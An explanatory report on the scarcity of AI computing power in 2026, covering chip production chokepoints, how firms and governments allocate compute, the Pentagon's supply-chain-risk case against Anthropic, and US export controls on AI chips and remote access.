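# Access to AI Computing Power as a Cause of Conflict Between States and Firms

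## What AI compute is, why it is scarce and who holds it

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the word also covers the chips and data centres that supply it. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, needs enormous amounts of compute. This compute comes from specialised processors called AI chips, which are made by a few companies and located mostly in the United States and China. The American government has limited sales of the best chips to China since October 2022, and since late 2025 even buyers with money and permission have struggled to get as many as they want. Researchers are increasingly studying whether rivalry over this supply could lead to commercial conflict, coercion or war. Answering that question requires understanding what the chips do, why nobody can quickly make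 more of them, and who controls where they go.

### What the chips do

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) treats data, algorithms and computing power, or compute, as the three technical inputs to any AI system. A modern model is a neural network, in practice a very long list of adjustable numbers. During training, thousands of chips run data through the network and repeatedly adjust the numbers to improve its outputs. Training takes more computation than any other part of building a model. The developer then runs copies of the finished model to answer users. This is called inference, and every answer takes further computation. The cost of inference therefore grows with the number of customers, while the cost of training does not. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used about half its compute in 2025 for research and training and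 the other half to serve around a billion users, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry's inputs.

Developers want more compute because models trained with more of it tend to do better on tests of reasoning and mathematics. According to *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), this relationship has held for over a decade and across several orders of magnitude, but nobody knows whether it will continue. Developers that want to keep up need a growing number of chips, because better chips supply only part of the growth in training compute. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an Epoch AI analysis that attributes about 40 per cent of that growth to using more chips, 27 per cent to faster chips and the rest to longer training runs.

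As software becomes more efficient, developers need less compute to reach a given level of performance. In late 2024 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, matched the performance of OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 at roughly a tenth of the training cost, and John Villasenor argued for the Brookings Institution that scarcity of chips was pushing Chinese firms into useful inventions. IAPS replies that developers use such savings to build larger models and serve more users, and that if having fewer chips were an advantage, governments would be taxing chip imports instead of making deals to get them. I think IAPS is right about total demand, but its argument doesn't establish how much compute a follower needs. A state content with last year's capabilities can get by on much less than the leader. Sastry and colleagues add that some specialised systems, including ones with military uses, need little compute.

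Compute is an unusual input to AI because it is physical. People can share an algorithm or a dataset and still have it, but a chip is in one building and does one job at a time, so owners can count their chips and stop others from using them.

### From a design to a running data centre

Nvidia is the main designer of AI chips. By the end of 2025, it accounted for about half of the units that the large designers had sold and over 66 per cent of the AI computing capacity in use, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Google designs its own line, the TPU, with the American firm Broadcom, and Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei also design AI chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the chips for nearly all of these designers except Huawei, which has to use a separate manufacturing chain. Most of TSMC's factories are in Taiwan, within reach of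 a Chinese attack.

TSMC builds the circuits on discs of silicon called wafers. The finest layers require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which make features smaller than a virus and come only from ASML in the Netherlands. Workers then cut the finished wafer into logic dies, the parts that do the arithmetic. Each die needs data at great speed, which it gets from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory beside the logic on the same chip. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make almost all HBM. They ship it to TSMC, which joins memory and logic in a step called advanced packaging.

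The finished chips go into data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Each chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, roughly as much as a microwave oven. OpenAI's share of the world's data centres used 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, enough for some 1.5 million American homes. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), the wait for a grid connection in the United States can itself last years.

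Several of these stages are chokepoints, with so few suppliers that whoever controls one can cut others off. Output can also grow only as fast as the slowest stage, which has changed over time. Packaging held production back in 2023. In 2024 and 2025 the usual complaint was a shortage of electricity, and in 2026 it is a shortage of logic wafers and memory.

### The shortage of 2026

*American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips*, published in May 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, brings together most of the evidence of the chip shortage. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines, which make both Nvidia's Vera Rubin and Google's latest TPU, ran at about 70 per cent of capacity in early 2025. Since late 2025 they have run near 100 per cent and at times above it, partly because TSMC is putting off maintenance. In November 2025 TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said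 demand was about three times what its advanced lines could produce. Customers have booked the newer 2-nanometre lines through 2028, and they booked all the capacity of a planned fourth factory in Arizona before construction began. A new fabrication plant, or fab, takes two to four years to build and sometimes longer.

Memory is also scarce. Some prices for DRAM, the working memory of phones and computers, rose by more than 600 per cent in 2025, and some for flash storage by more than 300 per cent. HBM is made of stacked DRAM and uses three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, so AI orders quickly reduce the supply for other buyers. Analysts expected the shortage to shrink the personal computer market by 11 per cent and the smartphone market by 13 per cent in 2026.

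Chipmakers could have expanded capacity earlier, but they held back because they had overbuilt during the pandemic shortage. Customers had placed double orders to make sure they got some chips, manufacturers expanded to meet those orders, and much of the demand turned out not to exist. Overbuilding is a bigger problem for memory chips than for logic chips, and cycles of boom and bust have cut the number of significant memory producers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three. TSMC and the main memory firms spent less on new capacity in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, just as the AI boom took off.

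The same history is a reason to treat Wei's factor of three with some care. Buyers who fear a shortage over-order, and Wei has admitted to being nervous about whether AI demand is real. Many of the other statements that CNAS collects come from executives who are explaining heavy spending to investors, and CNAS itself argues for keeping chips away from China, a policy that a shortage makes more persuasive. Rental prices are harder to inflate with such statements. In the spring of 2026 the H100, a 2023 Nvidia chip, cost more to rent than it had several years before, although a chip's rent should fall every year as newer ones do the same work for less. An index of rental prices for the newer B200 rose from about $4.40 an hour in January to over $5 in mid-March. Purchase prices are poorer evidence of scarcity because they also reflect improvements in the chips. The H100 cost six times as much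 at release as Nvidia's flagship of 2016, but Epoch AI calculates that it did seventeen times as much computation per dollar.

Supply has since grown quickly. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a running collection of its findings, estimated that newly sold computing capacity was doubling every nine months. Between the second and third quarters, Broadcom doubled the computing power of the TPUs it shipped, to about 2 million H100-equivalents. The third-quarter shipments alone exceeded all the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. A chip's H100-equivalent is its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of an H100, so the measure ignores memory and networking, which matter a good deal in practice.

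Even so, the shortage does not seem to have ended. In an overview updated on 18 November, Epoch AI still reports that demand exceeds supply, although its remarks on memory are based on conditions in late 2025 and it gives no new rental prices. Forecasts from the spring differ on when the shortage will end. Wei expected supply to meet demand in 2027, while the head of SK Hynix thought the memory shortage could last until 2030. Frontier developers may feel the shortage more later on. In May, Epoch AI noted that they did not yet use most of the world's AI compute, so for now they can grow faster than total production by taking a larger share of it, but within a few years there may be little left to take.

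### Limits of production, price and law

"Scarcity" covers three different situations here, and they call for different remedies.

Chip production reaches its limit when the fabs are full. Much of the output is committed under long contracts, so extra capacity may be unavailable at any price. TSMC reportedly turned down requests for more from Nvidia and Broadcom, two of its largest customers. Easing the shortage requires more fabs, memory plants and power lines, but these take years to build, and until they are ready someone has to decide which customers wait.

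Price limits access when chips are available but would-be users can't afford them. University researchers are the standard example. The United States subsidises their computing through the National AI Research Resource, for which Congress approved $30 million through fiscal year 2026. CNAS calculates that private companies were investing about $23,000 in AI for every dollar of that funding, and it wants Congress to spend more. A subsidy helps its recipients, but when chip production is also at its limit, it creates few new chips and mostly moves computing time from one user to another.

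A legal limit exists when a government forbids a sale that the buyer can pay for and the seller can supply. Chinese firms face this limit on Nvidia's best chips because of American export controls, laws that require a licence before listed goods go abroad. They could get the chips through a licence, a rule change or smuggling, but new fabs in Arizona would not help them. Law can also create a production limit further up the supply chain. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that the share could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory, which the controls also cover.

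The three limits may also matter differently for conflict. No one in particular is to blame when factories are full, and high prices can be blamed at most on richer competitors. An export ban, however, is a decision that a particular government made and could reverse, so the state it targets has a grievance and knows whom to blame. The limits also affect one another. When doubts about licences held up sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in March 2026, Nvidia moved its TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin chips for American customers, so a legal restriction on Chinese buyers eased a production limit for American ones.

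### Who holds it

The United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent, according to commonly cited figures. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo, uses these figures to argue that middle-sized countries should pool their resources. They come from the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which adds up the performance of the large AI computing clusters its compilers identified in each country.

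These are therefore shares of a sample that is far from complete. The memo's chart gives the United States 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025. Two months later, OpenAI alone was using 1,743,000, by Epoch AI's central estimate. The proportions could still be right if the sample missed the same fraction of each country's compute, but there is reason to doubt that it does. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese numbers in Epoch AI's cluster data as lower bounds because so much of China's computing infrastructure is hidden.

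Another method is to count chips by how they were obtained. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, adds up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and chips in other countries that Chinese users access remotely. The total is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, roughly twelve times the memo's figure for China. A separate calculation, based on what China's models would need for training and daily use, gave nearly the same result. ChinaTalk still claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude, mainly because smuggling and foreign rentals are hard to observe.

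Epoch AI's estimate of 27 October 2026 is the newest for national shares and uses customs records and data on domestic production. It puts 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The difference between this 10 per cent and the earlier 15 per cent does not show a Chinese decline, because the earlier figure describes known clusters at one moment and the new one covers several years of deliveries. Still, the American lead seems to be growing. Banyan Hill's investor newsletter *Chart of the Week*, a second-hand source, reports yearly Epoch AI figures in which the American share of new compute rises from 60–63 per cent in 2022–24 to 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. Smuggling makes any such count uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents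 were smuggled into China through 2025, and its median of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute China has.

All these shares depend on what it means for a country to "have" compute. Most simply, it means that the chips are in the country. But OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, and a customer can just as easily rent from another country. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that in November 2026 about a fifth of China's compute supply was in foreign data centres, many of them in Southeast Asia. If a Chinese firm rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia, they count as Malaysia's compute by location but China's by user. The US also has some control over these chips, because under a rule of 16 November suppliers need a US licence to send chips to a foreign data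 centre that gives Chinese companies more than a small cluster's worth of access. The rule does not currently apply if the same firm rents chips in Virginia.

Further up the supply chain, too, the firms that hold an activity can be based in a different country from the one where it takes place. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the chain into 137 elements and record which ones each country's firms hold and which ones take place on its territory. Swiss firms hold nine elements, only one of which takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese firms hold one, while four take place in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov stress that neither holding an element through its firms nor hosting it is enough to show that a country's government has control.

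Governments bargaining over chips seem to care where the chips will be located, who will run them and what obligations will come with access. CEPA reports that the discussion was about these questions when Washington considered letting the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 or more advanced Nvidia chips a year.

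## How firms divide scarce chips and how governments intervene at home

CNAS reports that TSMC reserves some of its scarce advanced capacity for customers with a long record of steady orders, such as Apple, even when that means accepting a lower price, rather than selling all of it to the highest bidder. A new fab has to earn money for many years, and TSMC's managers worry that AI demand will collapse during that time. A phone maker that orders every year may therefore be worth more to them than an AI developer that pays more now but could cancel later.

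### How buyers get a place in the queue

Long-term contracts decide much of the remaining allocation. Customers reserve capacity well before they need the chips, and latecomers get what is left. During the pandemic, carmakers cancelled chip orders when they expected a downturn, and by the time car sales recovered, the chipmakers had given their capacity to other customers. Cars worth tens of thousands of dollars sat unfinished because they lacked chips costing a few dollars. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated the industry's lost revenue for 2021 at $210 billion.

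Google seems to have had a milder version of the same problem. According to press reports that CNAS cites, it had not secured enough manufacturing capacity to meet its 2026 chip production targets. Industry analysts also cut their forecast of Google's output for the year from four million chips to three million, reportedly because of a shortage of advanced packaging. Neither account comes from Google. Shipments of its TPUs grew quickly later in the year, so the shortfall slowed its growth without stopping it. Being a large customer doesn't guarantee more capacity, since TSMC reportedly refused it even to Nvidia and Broadcom.

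Buyers can improve their position by taking over some of the supplier's risk. A customer that pays in advance gives the supplier cash for a new production line and loses money if it cancels. Similarly, a cloud company may buy a stake in an AI developer that agrees to spend much of the money on renting the cloud company's chips. In *Computational Power and AI*, a guide from the AI Now Institute, Vipra and Myers West (2023) trace Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI to OpenAI's need for compute. They also describe a $2.3 billion loan to CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing, secured by its Nvidia H100s. Such deals can make demand look firmer than it is, because the supplier's own money pays for some of the orders, and this makes it harder for a chipmaker to judge whether AI demand is real.

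AI developers also ration the compute they have. In March 2026 Anthropic tightened subscribers' limits on using Claude at peak hours. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in April that the company's most intense internal conversations were about which teams got compute. Developers can also raise prices, train smaller models or cut research, but CNAS points out that each of these reduces their revenue or slows their progress. A firm that loses production capacity at TSMC therefore risks falling behind its competitors.

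### Disputes over chips and disputes over models

A customer and a supplier can secure computing power and demand for it through an exclusive deal. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025. The arrangement gave OpenAI a supply and Microsoft a large customer, but it also restricted OpenAI's ability to go elsewhere when Microsoft ran short. This happened in 2023, when Microsoft was reportedly rationing access to its hardware and had considered sharing servers with Oracle.

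Smaller developers have less to bargain with. Vipra and Myers West argue that a start-up building models has little choice but to seek computing credits or a contract from one of the big cloud companies, which have an incentive to make leaving difficult. In a January 2025 report on investments by Microsoft, Amazon and Google in AI developers, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission warned that such partnerships could affect other firms' access to computing and make it costly for the developer to change provider. These concerns about market power don't establish that any supplier has illegally kept chips from a rival.

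These cases all concern chips or computing time on them, whereas the break between OpenAI and Cursor concerns access to finished models. Cursor makes programming software that runs on models from several developers. In August 2026, after SpaceX had bought Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models. SpaceX also owns the developer of the Grok models, which competes with OpenAI.

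A refusal to supply chips is less likely to be hostile than a refusal to provide an AI model, but it is harder to get around. TSMC turned customers away because its lines were full, and it would presumably have served them if it could. OpenAI could have kept serving Cursor but stopped because of Cursor's owner. Cursor can send its users' requests to another developer's model, whereas a chip designer that TSMC turns away has almost nowhere to go, since TSMC makes roughly 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips.

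### What a government can order

Governments can change this allocation in several ways. The US Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President put orders he considers necessary for national defence ahead of a company's other business. A company that can fill such an order generally has to accept it, and the Act protects it from claims by customers whose deliveries it delays as a result. The President can also allocate materials, services and facilities directly. For compute, this could mean requiring a cloud company to give the military its next free cluster, or Nvidia to ship to a government laboratory first. This would not increase the supply of chips, at least in the short run, and other customers would wait longer. It would also have little effect on TSMC's factories in Taiwan, where the US government can only request priority.

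A government that buys a lot can also intervene less visibly, by setting contract terms that suppliers accept to keep its business. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed his department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The clause gives suppliers no say over which lawful purposes their models are used for.

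Two laws also let the US Secretary of Defense exclude a company from certain purchases as a "supply chain risk". The older is section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code. Congress passed it in 2010 out of concern that a globalised technology industry left military systems open to attack, and it covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, section 4713 of title 41, comes from a 2018 act on the security of federal purchasing. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used both against Anthropic in March 2026.

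### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute between the U.S. defence department and Anthropic is about access to a model rather than chips, but it is the best recent test of how far a government can go against one of its own AI companies. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions, and Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing laws.

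On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without its restrictions. Nobody has tested whether the Act allows that. The Commerce Department's rules for priority orders let a supplier turn down a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, so a company in Anthropic's position could argue that it may refuse, though it might not win. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon chose the supply chain designation. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

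Read literally, that announcement threatened Anthropic's rented compute, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do business with the military. A ban on any commercial activity with Anthropic would have made them choose between the Pentagon and one of their largest customers. The government later adopted a narrower reading. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a note from the law firm Wiley, the Justice Department told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

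The government's case for the designation rested on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, that it had demanded an approval role in operational decisions, and that it had become increasingly hostile in the press. Anthropic replied that the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and was applying a law meant for saboteurs to a supplier that had stated its terms openly.

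On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company under the First Amendment and denied it due process under the Fifth, and that Hegseth had exceeded his authority by banning contractors' dealings with Anthropic. According to the evidence before her, Anthropic cannot alter, shut down or see into a model after delivering it. The supposed approval role came from an offer to let the department telephone for an exception to the two limits. Lin also thought the government's conduct was hard to reconcile with its fears. Hegseth had just proposed to treat Anthropic as essential to national security, and on 4 March, the day Anthropic received its designation, Michael wrote to its chief executive that the two sides were "very close". Lin permanently blocked the designation but left the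 department free to choose another supplier by lawful means, MeriTalk reports.

Her ruling covered only section 3252. Anthropic had to challenge the section 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, and lost two to one on 25 September. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Because Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would design the model to refuse tasks the department considered authorised. The majority did not accept good intentions as a defence. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes the dissenting judge,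 Karen LeCraft Henderson, whose view was that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

The majority said it did not dispute Lin's conclusions, and the two rulings concern different statutes, but they reached opposite results on free speech and due process. The judges also considered different risks. Lin's findings mainly concern what Anthropic can do to a model the department already has, while Katsas focused on what it might train into a model before delivery. Lin addressed that risk too, noting that the department and its cloud providers test every new version and that the government had not explained why their tests would miss a hidden bias. The core disagreement is over how much a court should require of a defence secretary who declines to trust a supplier, and Lin required much more than Katsas.

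The case is still open. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear it, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance. In an order of 8 April excerpted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), however, the same court's judges had called the questions "novel and difficult". Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though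 three cases are limited evidence for a forecast.

For now the department can bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it. In September, officials expected to have all classified work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Other parts of the government can still buy from the company. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that Anthropic had opened its cybersecurity model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to vetted public-sector security teams on Amazon's cloud for US government customers.

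The dispute seems to have been at least as much about who decides when a limit applies as about the two limits themselves. Hegseth complained that Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations. OpenAI says its own contracts with the department rule out mass domestic surveillance and using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reportedly dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, so the two companies' terms may be less alike than they sound.

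### Users who cannot pay

University researchers can't secure computing power by offering TSMC large long-term orders or selling Microsoft a stake. CNAS compares the $30 million for the National AI Research Resource with the roughly $690 billion of capital spending that the largest cloud companies planned for 2026. This somewhat overstates the gap, because not all of that $690 billion goes on AI, and most of what does will serve paying customers. Still, the public funding is small. At the March 2026 rental price of about $5 an hour for an Nvidia B200, $30 million would keep fewer than 700 of these chips running for a year, a tiny fraction of what OpenAI uses.

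A larger budget would help researchers but would not change who controls the supply of computing power. Vipra and Myers West objected that the original plan for the resource would have amounted to one or a few contracts with the big cloud companies, so public money meant to widen access would have gone to the firms that already dominated the supply.

High prices give manufacturers a reason to build, which is the usual economic argument in their favor. Asian chipmakers reportedly planned to invest about $136 billion in 2026, a quarter more than the year before, and Elon Musk has announced plans for fabs of his own. But a factory that opens in 2029 will not help a research group that loses its computing in 2026. Chipmakers also respond less to high prices than firms in most markets do, because they remember earlier gluts. The argument counts against capping prices or commandeering output, either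 of which would make a new fab less attractive, but a $30 million subsidy is far too small to have that effect.

### How far this resembles conflict between states

Like states, firms competing for compute hoard capacity, tie up suppliers and cut off customers that join a rival. But they have no prospect of gaining by force, and they can take disputes to court. If TSMC broke a contract with Nvidia, Nvidia could claim damages, even though one company is Taiwanese and the other American. Both can therefore plan around a promise of chips in 2028. Most disputes never reach court, because both sides can roughly predict how it would rule.

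A firm is less secure in a dispute with its own government. Judges can overrule the government, as Lin did, but they work slowly and tend to defer on military matters. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation during the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the supply of vital AI during an active military conflict. By the time the court ruled in September, the department had nearly finished replacing Claude. A firm can probably rely on the courts least in wartime, when a government would most want its compute.

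A foreign buyer that the American government cuts off has even weaker protection. Lin noted that section 3252 omits the hearing that contractors normally get before the government excludes them, presumably because most adversaries are foreign and have no right to due process. The buyer can ask for a licence, look for another supplier or appeal to its own government, but that government has no higher court that could order Washington to sell.

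## How US export controls ration compute abroad

Selling American AI chips to a foreign company may require a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the U.S. Commerce Department. BIS decides which sales need a licence and how readily to grant one, so it has a large say in who outside the United States can build or rent a big cluster. It doesn't set quotas of compute, and it requires no licence for sales to most friendly countries.

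### How a control works

Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, the end user and the end use. The BIS list of controlled goods describes AI chips by their performance and has separate entries for the chips and the servers built around them. BIS also sorts countries into groups. The most important here is D:5, which contains 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

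The end user matters because a Chinese company could otherwise have the chips delivered to a subsidiary abroad. Since November 2023, companies with headquarters in a D:5 country or in Macau have needed a licence wherever they take delivery. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement still applies, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Under an end-use control, a chip that could normally go to Norway without a licence needs one if the exporter knows that the buyer will use it for a listed purpose. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter can't protect itself by ignoring obvious signs.

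When a sale needs a licence, the outcome depends largely on the review policy. BIS may presume approval, judge each case on its merits, or presume denial. Changing the policy can open or close a market even if the list of controlled chips stays the same.

Most of these chips come from Taiwan, and many never pass through the United States. The US controls them through the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain foreign goods made with American technology, software or equipment. All advanced chip factories depend on such equipment. National Law Review (2026) notes that a controlled chip stays under US rules after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server. Sending the server on to another country (a re-export), or changing its user or use within the same country (an in-country transfer), may then require a licence.

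### Measuring a chip in TPP

BIS measures AI chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. A multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step in a neural network, counts as two operations. An H100 does about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,832 (989.5 × 16).

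Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so the formula includes bit length to stop a manufacturer from changing the result by quoting the speed at a different bit length. The H100 does about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, but its TPP is about the same for both. For a cluster, BIS adds up the chips' TPPs, so a thousand H100s have an "aggregate TPP" of about 15.8 million.

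Like the H100-equivalent, TPP leaves out memory. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory, which makes it considerably better at running large models.

### From the first ban to licensed sales

The first controls on AI chips, in October 2022, covered chips that both calculated fast and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded by legally selling China the A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly but kept nearly all the computing power of the restricted chips. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a history of the controls by a Washington think tank, lists designing chips to stay just under the thresholds as one of the gaps in the 2022 rules, along with technical oversights and illegal evasion. It also describes a wider strategy of denying China the chips, then the tools to make them, and finally the components of those tools.

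A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the test of connection speed from the rules. It controlled data-centre chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, along with some less powerful ones that had high performance for their area, so the A800 and H800 now needed licences. It also extended licensing to some 40 countries, many in the Middle East and Central Asia, through which China might get chips.

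The Biden administration went furthest in January 2025, a few days before it left office, with the AI Diffusion Rule (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025)). The rule divided the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips more or less freely, while arms-embargoed countries could expect refusal. All other countries, including India, Switzerland and Poland, faced a national cap, usually given as 790 million TPP (total processing performance) for 2025 to 2027. That equals about 49,900 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. Approved data-centre companies could build beyond the cap. Each customer could also buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year, roughly 1,700 advanced chips, without a licence, and these small orders didn't count towards the cap. The rule also covered the weights (the numbers that training produces) of some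 advanced models.

The caps addressed a real problem, since controls on China alone could be evaded through any third country. But they also limited how much AI dozens of friendly countries could host. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that industry and US partners and allies had protested against it. The administration promised a replacement, which took eighteen months to arrive.

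Meanwhile, the US loosened its policy on direct sales to China. President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect by moving chips of about that class from presumed denial to case-by-case review. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits.

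The licences came with supply conditions, set out in the Federal Register, that put American buyers first. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to customers for use in the United States. Exporters also have to show that production for China won't take foundry capacity from American users of similar or more advanced chips.

### Renting chips, and the Megaspeed case

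Chinese companies that couldn't buy Blackwell chips could still rent access to them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand entered lists of the top ten importers of AI chips as BIS tightened controls on sales to China. New data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers, and most of the industry thought this was lawful. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access the "path of least resistance" for users who can't import the hardware.

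Megaspeed International, based in Singapore, is the best-known company in this business. It provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia and bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). American investigators suspect it also sent chips into China, which would be illegal without a licence. Megaspeed denies diverting any.

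The investigation of Megaspeed has been slow. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department opened it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's sites, and the U.S. Justice Department later took over the criminal inquiry. Singapore and Malaysia are also investigating whether hardware routed through Malaysia went on elsewhere.

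The case shows why renting is hard to distinguish from smuggling. A large Malaysian order with Chinese customers behind it looks much the same to Nvidia either way, and someone has to count the chips in the building to tell the difference. The case also became a political scandal. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. Four days later BIS released its rule on remote access. Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, attributed the rule to that controversy, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Congress had wanted a similar rule since well before the scandal, so the scandal probably explains the rule's timing better than its content.

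The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. "Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Its central provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million in aggregate total processing performance (TPP) to companies from a D:5 country or Macau. It takes 758 Nvidia H100s, or 334 of the newer B200s, to pass that threshold. Chinese-owned companies count wherever they operate, and so does access through an intermediary. Holland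 & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that the preamble also covers a non-Chinese customer that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company.

DeepSeek reported that the final training run of V3, its late-2024 model, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. At that rate, the run would take about five months on 757 chips, the most that the threshold allows. A Chinese developer can therefore still rent enough computing power from one foreign data centre to train a model that was impressive two years ago, but training a model at today's frontier would take far too long.

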